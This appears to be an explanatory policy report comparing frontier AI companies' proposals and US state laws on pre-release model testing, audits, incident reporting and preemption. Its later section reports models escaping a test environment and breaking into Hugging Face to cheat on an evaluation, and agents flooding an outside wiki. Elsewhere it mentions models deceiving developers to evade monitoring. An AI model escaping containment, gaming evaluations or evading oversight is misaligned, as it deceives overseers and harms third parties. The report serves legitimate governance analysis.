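# What frontier AI companies say about model testing, job losses and transparency law

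## The companies, the laws and the kinds of evidence

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also train large models, though their other businesses are older and bigger. All seven have a commercial interest in how governments treat AI. Between them they publish policy papers, write to legislators, draft bills and pay lobbyists. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detail.

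The companies take positions on three questions. Who should test a new model for dangerous capabilities before its release, and what should happen if the results are bad? What should governments do for people whose jobs AI changes or eliminates? Should states be able to require developers to publish their safety practices, or should Congress set one national rule?

In the debate on jobs, wage insurance means paying displaced workers part of the difference when their next job pays less. A public wealth fund is a publicly managed investment fund whose returns go to citizens. The state laws on frontier AI do not deal with job losses, so most of the legal background below concerns testing and disclosure.

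### Four designs for testing before release

Pre-deployment testing covers a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. A developer first sets thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give expert help with a biological weapon. It tests the new model against them, adds safeguards if the model crosses one, and then decides whether those safeguards are good enough for release. The company's safety framework sets out this general procedure. A system card, published with a particular model, reports that model's tests, capabilities and limits.

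In the simplest design, the developer does all of this itself and publishes the results. The developer knows the model best and doesn't have to wait for an outside body. But the company that picks the threshold and runs the test also earns the revenue if the model passes. This design is still the minimum that current rules share. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with a European code of practice, a set of international commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

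An independent evaluator, meaning an outside body with no financial stake in the developer, can review the developer's work in two different ways. It can do a technical evaluation, in which it tests the model or re-examines the company's risk assessment. It can also do a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed its own framework and the law. A company with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance audit easily.

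A government body can also run the tests and advise the company, which then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI proposed a version of this in June 2026, with a mandatory federal evaluation before release. In a clause-by-clause review, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the evaluator could not stop a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. On that reading, the requirement's effectiveness depends on whether the agency has enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

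The remaining design gives government the legal power to stop, delay or reverse a release. Anthropic proposed this eight days after OpenAI's paper, modeling it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The quality of the tests matters much more under this design than when companies only report their own results, because a poor test with legal force can do more than mislead readers. It can keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official clearance. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that agreed methods do not yet exist for measuring loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up or carrying out the development of their successors), or even cyber and weapons capabilities. Recursive self-improvement is a problem for every design that takes effect only at release, because a company can use a model internally for months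 before anyone outside sees it.

### What the state laws require

The most ambitious state bill, California's SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), failed. It would have required developers to build in a full-shutdown capability before training, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations defining which models the law covered.

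Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He accepted the need for guardrails but wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). An expert working group followed, and then SB 53, a narrower bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, says SB 53 turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law and creates no new liability for harms that AI causes. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

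New York and Illinois then built on the same template. The comparison below uses the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
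|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Trains frontier models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
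| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

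Some dates come from law firm commentaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the start date for California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment that largely rewrote it on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the Illinois Senate's text, the duty to publish a framework, like the audits, does not start until 2028.

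A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total in a training run measures how much computing went into the model. The compute threshold, 10^26 FLOPs, is a hundred trillion trillion operations. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

All three laws target rare disasters. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

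The definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" is narrower than the phrase suggests. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does loss of control of a model. Under these definitions, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its most valuable model if nobody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

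The laws have some force because a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking a promise that was voluntary until the law took effect. The company still chooses what to promise, and it may change the promise if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. The fines are small for businesses of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

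None of the three laws sets a technical safety standard or has the state test models. The closest they come to requiring permission is in New York and Illinois, where a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Audit requirements were harder to pass than disclosure requirements. According to CSIS, the first RAISE bill included a third-party audit requirement that was dropped before signature, and SB 53 gained one in July 2025 but lost it in the final text. The California committee had wanted to delay audits until 2030 so that a young auditing industry could grow. Illinois requires them from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference among the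 three laws, and DLA Piper (2026) observes that where the California and New York laws differ, Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger version.

Under the Illinois Senate's text, the auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to review them at its offices. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These compliance audits check whether the developer met the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and the auditor does not have to test any models.

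### CAISI, the June 2026 order and preemption

The federal government tests models under agreements with the companies that develop them. Its main civilian evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, and CSIS links the name change to a wider retreat from the language of safety. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI entered agreements in May 2026, and CAISI has renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Meta and Amazon are not among these five companies.

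NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* promises evaluations before release and "targeted research". The tests concern national security and take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Secrecy presumably lets evaluators use sensitive knowledge about weapons and attacks, but it also limits what outsiders can learn about how a model did. Some of the center's work is more visible. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026, acronym spelled as published) reports on DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published to help agencies judge chemistry risks.

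Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a separate channel. The order is dated June 2, 2026, and PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) confirms that President Donald Trump signed it that day. The Institute for Security and Technology dates it June 1, the day before OpenAI's paper.

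The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models are covered. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI.

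Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". News and law firm accounts shortened this to a review before public release, but a developer may well give a model to selected partners first and to everyone else later. The draft order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

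On August 3 the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as a test of models' hacking abilities. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell what a participating company had agreed to do.

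The government still has some power over models even though testing is voluntary. CSIS notes that on June 12, ten days after the order, officials used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The directive restricts who may use a model under trade and security law, which is narrower than a general system for approving releases.

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can forbid them to regulate the subject at all. Much of the debate is about where between those two options a federal AI law should fall. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts them nationally. The administration has pressed for preemption since 2025, and a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge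 state AI laws in court.

The state laws already defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also overrides city and county rules on the same subject from 2025 onward. All three laws include a way for developers to meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

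### How firmly each kind of evidence commits a company

A company can easily publish a policy paper and later abandon its position. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023; its 2026 paper proposes an evaluator that cannot block them. Policy papers are the best source for a company's reasons, but they tend to be vague where a law would have to be exact. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions in OpenAI's paper depend on the phrase "severe risk", which the paper never defines.

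A letter on a named bill is firmer evidence, because it ties the company to a text that someone else wrote and that legislators may pass. The letter's date matters because bills change. In July 2025, SB 53 set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the committee's amendments would have added audits. The signed law sets the threshold at more than 50 and doesn't require audits, so support for one version is weak evidence of support for the other. Companies can also stay silent and let a trade association object.

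Draft legislation has to specify the threshold, the size of the fine, what a regulator must prove and which state laws it would override, all of which a paper can leave open. The draft can still be an opening position in negotiations, and a company can withdraw a clause that attracts criticism.

Payments to lobbyists and campaign groups show what a company thinks is worth spending money on, but often not which position it supported. Federal lobbying reports list bills and issues without the client's position on them, and money given to a campaign group supports everything the group does.

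Conduct is usually the hardest evidence to fake. A company that delays a model gives up revenue, and one that hands an unreleased model to CAISI risks exposing its secrets. Motives are still hard to infer, because a delay may have commercial or technical causes, and obeying a law is weak evidence that the company wanted it. Safety frameworks are now closer to conduct than other documents are, because since January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that breaks its own framework.

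## Policy papers on testing models before release

The two most detailed company proposals for testing came out in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, is a nine-page blueprint for a federal law. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies want Congress to require developers of the most capable models to accept outside scrutiny. After a bad test result, Anthropic would let a government agency seek fines and restrictions, while OpenAI would have an agency give advice and leave the decision to the developer.

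Khan's (2026) review for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has the same title as OpenAI's paper. Besides OpenAI's framework, it lists only one federal framework from a major AI lab, Anthropic's. Other kinds of evidence are needed to establish the views of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon on these design choices.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

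Anthropic's rules would cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOPs to train, and only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so it covers models that those laws leave out. The spending test also covers companies that have raised a lot of money but don't yet have much to sell. Anthropic wants an agency to review these criteria at least once a year. It expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model to fall over time, perhaps far enough that a threshold based on capabilities would work better.

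Developers would test for four risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. The list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the state laws include.

Developers would then publish three kinds of document. Two of them, the safety framework and the system card, already appear in state law, although Anthropic would require a new card only when a model on general release is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. The main addition is a risk report, in which a developer would have to describe, at least every six months, what its models can do in each of the four areas, which threats it is tracking, and how much risk remains after its safeguards. The report would cover every model the company offers to outsiders, plus any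 substantially riskier model that it uses only internally. Anthropic also says that a reader with only the public version should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

Anthropic's proposal would require incident reports within 15 days. Unlike the state laws, it would count theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

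Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the company's most capable models, and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether the report is rigorous, whether the redactions are justified, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the company's estimate of the risk. It could not reveal trade secrets or national security information, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism. This is a technical evaluation in the sense used above. Anthropic's plan requires less on compliance. Each year the developer would certify that it had followed its own safety framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation.

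Anthropic then describes how an agency might get the power to act. The agency would read the documents and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with safeguards.

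Only the last one concerns danger. The agency could act on the others, which are about procedure, without any sign that a model was unsafe.

The remedies would include fines for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict a model already in use. Separate civil penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would increase with repeated violations and the company's global revenue.

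Anthropic suggests several ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Legislators could require it to go to court for every remedy, with fast-tracked cases or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. They could let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a quick route to judicial review. Anthropic presents the remedies and limits as options that legislators can combine, and suggests that a government could start with something lighter.

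Anthropic's framework does not require the outside evaluator to finish before a model goes on sale. The evaluator reviews the most recent risk report, which may be months old, and any finding of danger has to concern models "as deployed". Read literally, these terms would let a company release a model in January and get the first outside assessment of it in the spring. Amodei's essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes a stricter system in which a third party must test the models and the government can block or reverse a release. Congress could write that version into law because Anthropic's list of remedies is open-ended, but it would have to add its own deadline for the outside evaluation.

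### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to establish CAISI permanently in law and fund it properly. The agency currently tests models under voluntary agreements. Under the plan, its director would report to the commerce secretary or another Cabinet-level official. CAISI could hire quickly, offer competitive pay and use classified computers, and other agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyberattacks and weapons.

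The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI gives no date for this and doesn't say who would decide that the agency was ready. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk the finished product poses. Congress would also need to define which later versions require a new evaluation, so that developers could keep releasing small updates.

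CAISI would then recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish both the findings and its response to them. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's stated reasons are that releasing models in steps is beneficial and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI argues that democratic governments must set the rules for AI, though under its plan they would not decide on any particular model.

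Large frontier developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and with their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois will require from 2028. Developers above certain capability thresholds would undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations, which would send the results to CAISI. These assessments would first cover progress toward recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, and security and monitoring.

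The technical assessments deal better than the rest of the blueprint with models nobody outside the company has seen. OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. Assessors would need a way to measure it in order to track it, and OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable measure.

The blueprint sets no numerical thresholds for compute, revenue or spending. Its list of risks is somewhat longer than Anthropic's and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It would also create a commercial incentive that Anthropic's framework lacks, by requiring federal agencies to keep frontier systems off government devices until the systems have gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

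### One model under both proposals

Suppose a company has $2 billion a year in AI revenue and has trained a model using 3×10^25 FLOPs. An evaluation shows that the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company's safeguards do not reduce the risk enough.

Anthropic's framework would cover a company whose model is at three times the compute threshold and whose revenue is four times the revenue threshold. The company would have to publish a summary of its test results, and intentionally misleading anyone about them would be a further offense. Releasing the model despite a written finding that it is dangerous would also be a violation, whether the finding came from the outside evaluator or the company's own assessment. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on the company's next covered models and, if the danger were extreme enough, limits on the current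 one. In the version that relies on the courts, the agency would have to sue, though it might get a temporary order while the case was pending.

The outcome is less clear if the company has not yet released the model. Unless the company was already using it internally and the law counted that as deployment, the finding would not concern a model "as deployed", and the agency would have no obvious violation to act on. The deterrent at that stage is the prospect of later penalties, which may be why Anthropic writes of authority to "block or deter".

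The first problem with OpenAI's blueprint is that the law it proposes might not apply to this model. OpenAI wants federal legislation to build on the state laws, and the model used less than a third of their 10^26 compute threshold. If Congress kept that threshold, the model could be released to the public without any CAISI evaluation.

If Congress set a weaker requirement, CAISI would test the model, report the biological-weapons risk and recommend changes, such as stricter blocking of questions about pathogens. The company could accept the advice, or release the model unchanged as long as it published the finding and explained its decision. A company that did so would face bad publicity and possibly lawsuits if someone used the model to cause harm. If CAISI ran out of time, the company could release the model without waiting for the finding, although federal agencies would presumably have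 to keep it off their own systems.

Now give the same model to a smaller company, with $300 million in AI revenue and $600 million in research spending.

| Anthropic's test | Threshold | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOPs | 3×10^25: met | 3×10^25: met |
| AI revenue per year | Over $500 million | $2 billion: met | $300 million: not met |
| AI research spending per year | Over $1 billion | Not needed | $600 million: not met |
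| Covered? | Compute and either money test | Yes | No |

The smaller company meets neither money test, and the two amounts cannot be added together. It would not have to publish a risk report or hire an evaluator, and the agency would have no power over it, even though its model would be just as useful to someone building a weapon. Anthropic chose the money tests to single out very large developers, based on its current understanding of what it takes to train a dangerous model. The annual review could lower the amounts, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

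OpenAI's blueprint might cover the smaller company better, because it ties the CAISI evaluation to the model's capabilities rather than its developer's size. The annual compliance audit applies to "large" developers, so it would probably not cover that company. The evaluation might not either, because OpenAI wrote in September that federal safety requirements should apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems.

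### Should government be able to block a model?

Anthropic used to ask for less regulation, supporting disclosure laws that it hoped would produce the evidence for narrower rules later. Amodei says this was because the dangers of AI in 2023 and 2024 were too vague to legislate against, and early rules might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. He says the company saw this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where 95 percent of the effort to comply with a fixed list of requirements could easily go to things that turned out to matter very little.

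Amodei now thinks there is enough evidence of the risks. He points mainly to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as his essay, says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expects biological risks to follow. He compares AI to cars, drugs and especially airplanes, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed or operated. Governments don't rely on aircraft makers to publish their test results and leave passengers to judge whether the planes are safe.

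The comparison with aircraft certification supports outside testing in general more than it supports any particular test. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft against engineering standards refined over decades, but nobody has comparable standards for loss of control of an AI system. Amodei's warning about rigid lists is also a reason not to write such standards too soon. Anthropic's framework therefore relies on the evaluator's overall judgment of risk instead of a pass mark. That is sensible while the science is young, but it makes the result depend heavily on one evaluator's opinion.

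Aircraft also stay under someone's control after they are sold, and a regulator can ground them. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. Authority to reverse a release is therefore of little use for open-weight models, and any block has to come before release. Khan makes a related point about incident reporting, which assumes that the developer can see how people are using its model.

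The best argument for a power to block, in my reading of the two papers side by side, would come from irreversible harm.

 

Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint relies on disclosure before a release and liability after it. That combination may be adequate for most harms, but it is weakest for the catastrophic harms that both proposals address, because a lawsuit cannot reverse the damage from a biological attack.

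Opponents mainly argue that governments misuse such powers, and they had a new example two days after Anthropic's paper. The export control order of June 12 concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer to comply. In Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected that a few officials had taken down a product used by millions of people over concerns they did not explain. Chilson and Thierer expect companies to hold back new models if this continues. They also oppose the kind of licensing they think Anthropic wants, and ask Congress for a statute with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

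Others drew a conclusion closer to Anthropic's. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the order rushed, opaque and legally dubious, and suggested it could strengthen the case for a predictable legal process. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described how improvised the existing process was. Amazon took its concerns about the models to the Treasury secretary, who happened to be involved because large banks planned to use Mythos.

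The June order is better evidence against unlimited discretion than against a blocking power limited by listed triggers and a judge. It also weakens the idea that a law without a veto leaves the decision to developers. Before the order, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) defended OpenAI's design on roughly these grounds in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He argued that if an evaluation produced a sufficiently alarming result, national security officials would act whether or not a statute said they could, and the major labs would cooperate. He was right that officials would act, so companies under OpenAI's plan would still risk a sudden block, without the limits that Anthropic's plan would place on it.

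Barring the agency from acting on its own assessment could delay its response to a dangerous model. It could hold classified evidence of the danger and still have to wait for an evaluator or the developer to reach the same conclusion in writing. The limit could also be weak. Anthropic says that, ideally, a government agency would be able to do the independent evaluations itself. If the same agency both evaluated and enforced, its own opinion would become the finding that allowed it to act, so Congress would need to separate the two jobs.

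A shortage of evaluators would burden developers under Anthropic's plan and put the public at risk under OpenAI's. Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist, yet its framework would require developers to start using them within six months. A developer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator, or whose evaluator was too busy to do thorough work, might be in violation through no fault of its own. Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI were short of evaluators, the model would be released unexamined. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

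To address the shortage of evaluators, Anthropic suggests government funding, published standards and possibly licensing. It also worries about companies choosing lenient evaluators, and proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment requires a pool of good evaluators, so it could not help much in the early years.

Some critics suspect that large companies want rules that keep others out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations on the day Anthropic's paper appeared. Chilson and Thierer quote David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing earlier that month and released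 Fable 5 the same week, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted.

The framework's details only partly fit this suspicion. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and modest research spending would have no obligations, while Anthropic would face fines that grow with its revenue. But the burden would fall on a company about to become a serious competitor. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier tier, and the comparison also applies to Anthropic's framework. The effect would depend on the cost of compliance, which neither company estimates.

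### What would have to exist first

Khan's broader criticism is that OpenAI's blueprint reads like a list of duties Congress could enact together, although several can't work until the methods, standards and staff they depend on are in place. CAISI can't run mandatory evaluations without agreed test methods, a definition of the models that need testing, and enough staff. Annual audits need common standards and people qualified to apply them. Assessments of recursive self-improvement need a way to measure it, and the ban on government use of unevaluated models needs a recognized evaluation. Khan expects this preparation to take years.

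Congress needs only a vote to override state laws. If it did that first, those laws could disappear long before the federal system worked. OpenAI's text offers some protection, since it calls for a phased approach and would override state laws only with the federal framework "in place". But it doesn't define "in place", which could mean the day the president signed the law, even if CAISI were still years away from its first mandatory evaluation.

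Other agencies would still need channels for passing classified information about weapons to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and CAISI's staff would need clearances to receive it. A draft House bill from the same week implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the computing needed for tests is fairly cheap, but that the money would fall short for secure facilities and for the salaries CAISI would need to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Definitions can also take a long time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

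Khan also worries about who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with frontier developers and to use measurements that the developers supply. The companies know most about the subject, so shutting them out would produce worse tests. But a benchmark for recursive self-improvement would effectively determine which models count as dangerous, and a company could gain more from a small change to the benchmark than from a change to the statute. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and giving CAISI the final say over the text. CAISI would also have to hire people from the labs, and OpenAI's paper does not propose recusal rules or waiting periods for them.

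Khan's simplest suggestion is that the government do the assessments itself. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine. With about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up, and the companies it examined would not be paying it. Anthropic describes something close to this as the ideal, but both companies still leave much of the work to private organizations, at least at first.

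Some of the criticism also applies to Anthropic. Its framework depends on the undefined phrase "significant risk" and on evaluators who mostly don't exist yet. It handles secrecy better than OpenAI's plan, under which a developer would write its own transparency report and choose what to leave out. Khan points out that a compliance audit would not check whether that report was complete. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would read the full version and tell the public whether the omissions were reasonable.

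### What OpenAI added by September

In July two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

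OpenAI's June proposal would also have missed the incident, because it limited reporting to incidents "involving deployed models". Anthropic's definition would probably have missed it as well. Nobody stole a model's weights or suffered an injury, so the incident would have counted only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or under evaluation. On September 9 its chief global affairs officer set out the company's wider proposals in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and to demonstrate that their safeguards work, but he doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration.

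He also wants to require developers to notify another organization promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation gets around that organization's security without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. This would have covered Hugging Face. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but was still working out which ones.

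Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, described OpenAI as asking Congress for evaluation gates before deployment. That fits the CAISI evaluation in the June blueprint, which Lehane's post endorses again. The post also describes a new gate that OpenAI adopted itself. Before making its Astra model more widely available inside the company, OpenAI required the model to go through an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This check comes much earlier than one before public release, and it might catch a model that is dangerous to its own developer. Lehane did not ask Congress to impose it on other companies.

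Monitoring during development is expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told him that such requirements could protect established companies from competition if they eventually applied to smaller ones. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

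The September demands would not change the result for the company whose model poses a biological-weapons risk, because monitoring and breach notices deal with what a model does by itself, and the danger in that example comes from what a user might do with it. Lehane called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose giving CAISI the veto that the June paper had ruled out.

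The notice rule would leave gaps even for a model's own misbehavior. Four days before Lehane's post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. If the wiki let anyone edit it, the agents may not have bypassed any security controls, and in that case OpenAI would not have had to notify the wiki's owner. The company promised a separate framework for reporting such misalignment incidents, which would start as a voluntary effort.

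## Company leaders' statements on testing and the pace of development

In essays, interviews and posts, the heads of AI companies often go further than their companies' policy papers. Until the summer of 2026 they mostly argued about who should test a finished model. By September several were also saying that the industry was building new models too fast. Because a chief executive can say that without changing anything at the company, the statements that count most contain a promise that outsiders can check and that doesn't depend on rivals or governments acting first.

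### Hassabis's standards body and Altman's forum

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates Wall Street under federal oversight. AI companies would probably pay most of the new body's costs, which would be high because it would need top researchers and a lot of computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

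Hassabis proposes that the standards body use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, and raise the threshold as AI improves. His proposal would therefore cover small companies with dangerous models, which Anthropic's June framework exempts. It would also cover foreign and open models.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis therefore supports a power to block releases, as Amodei did in June, but only once the tests work. Like OpenAI, he doesn't say who would decide whether they work.

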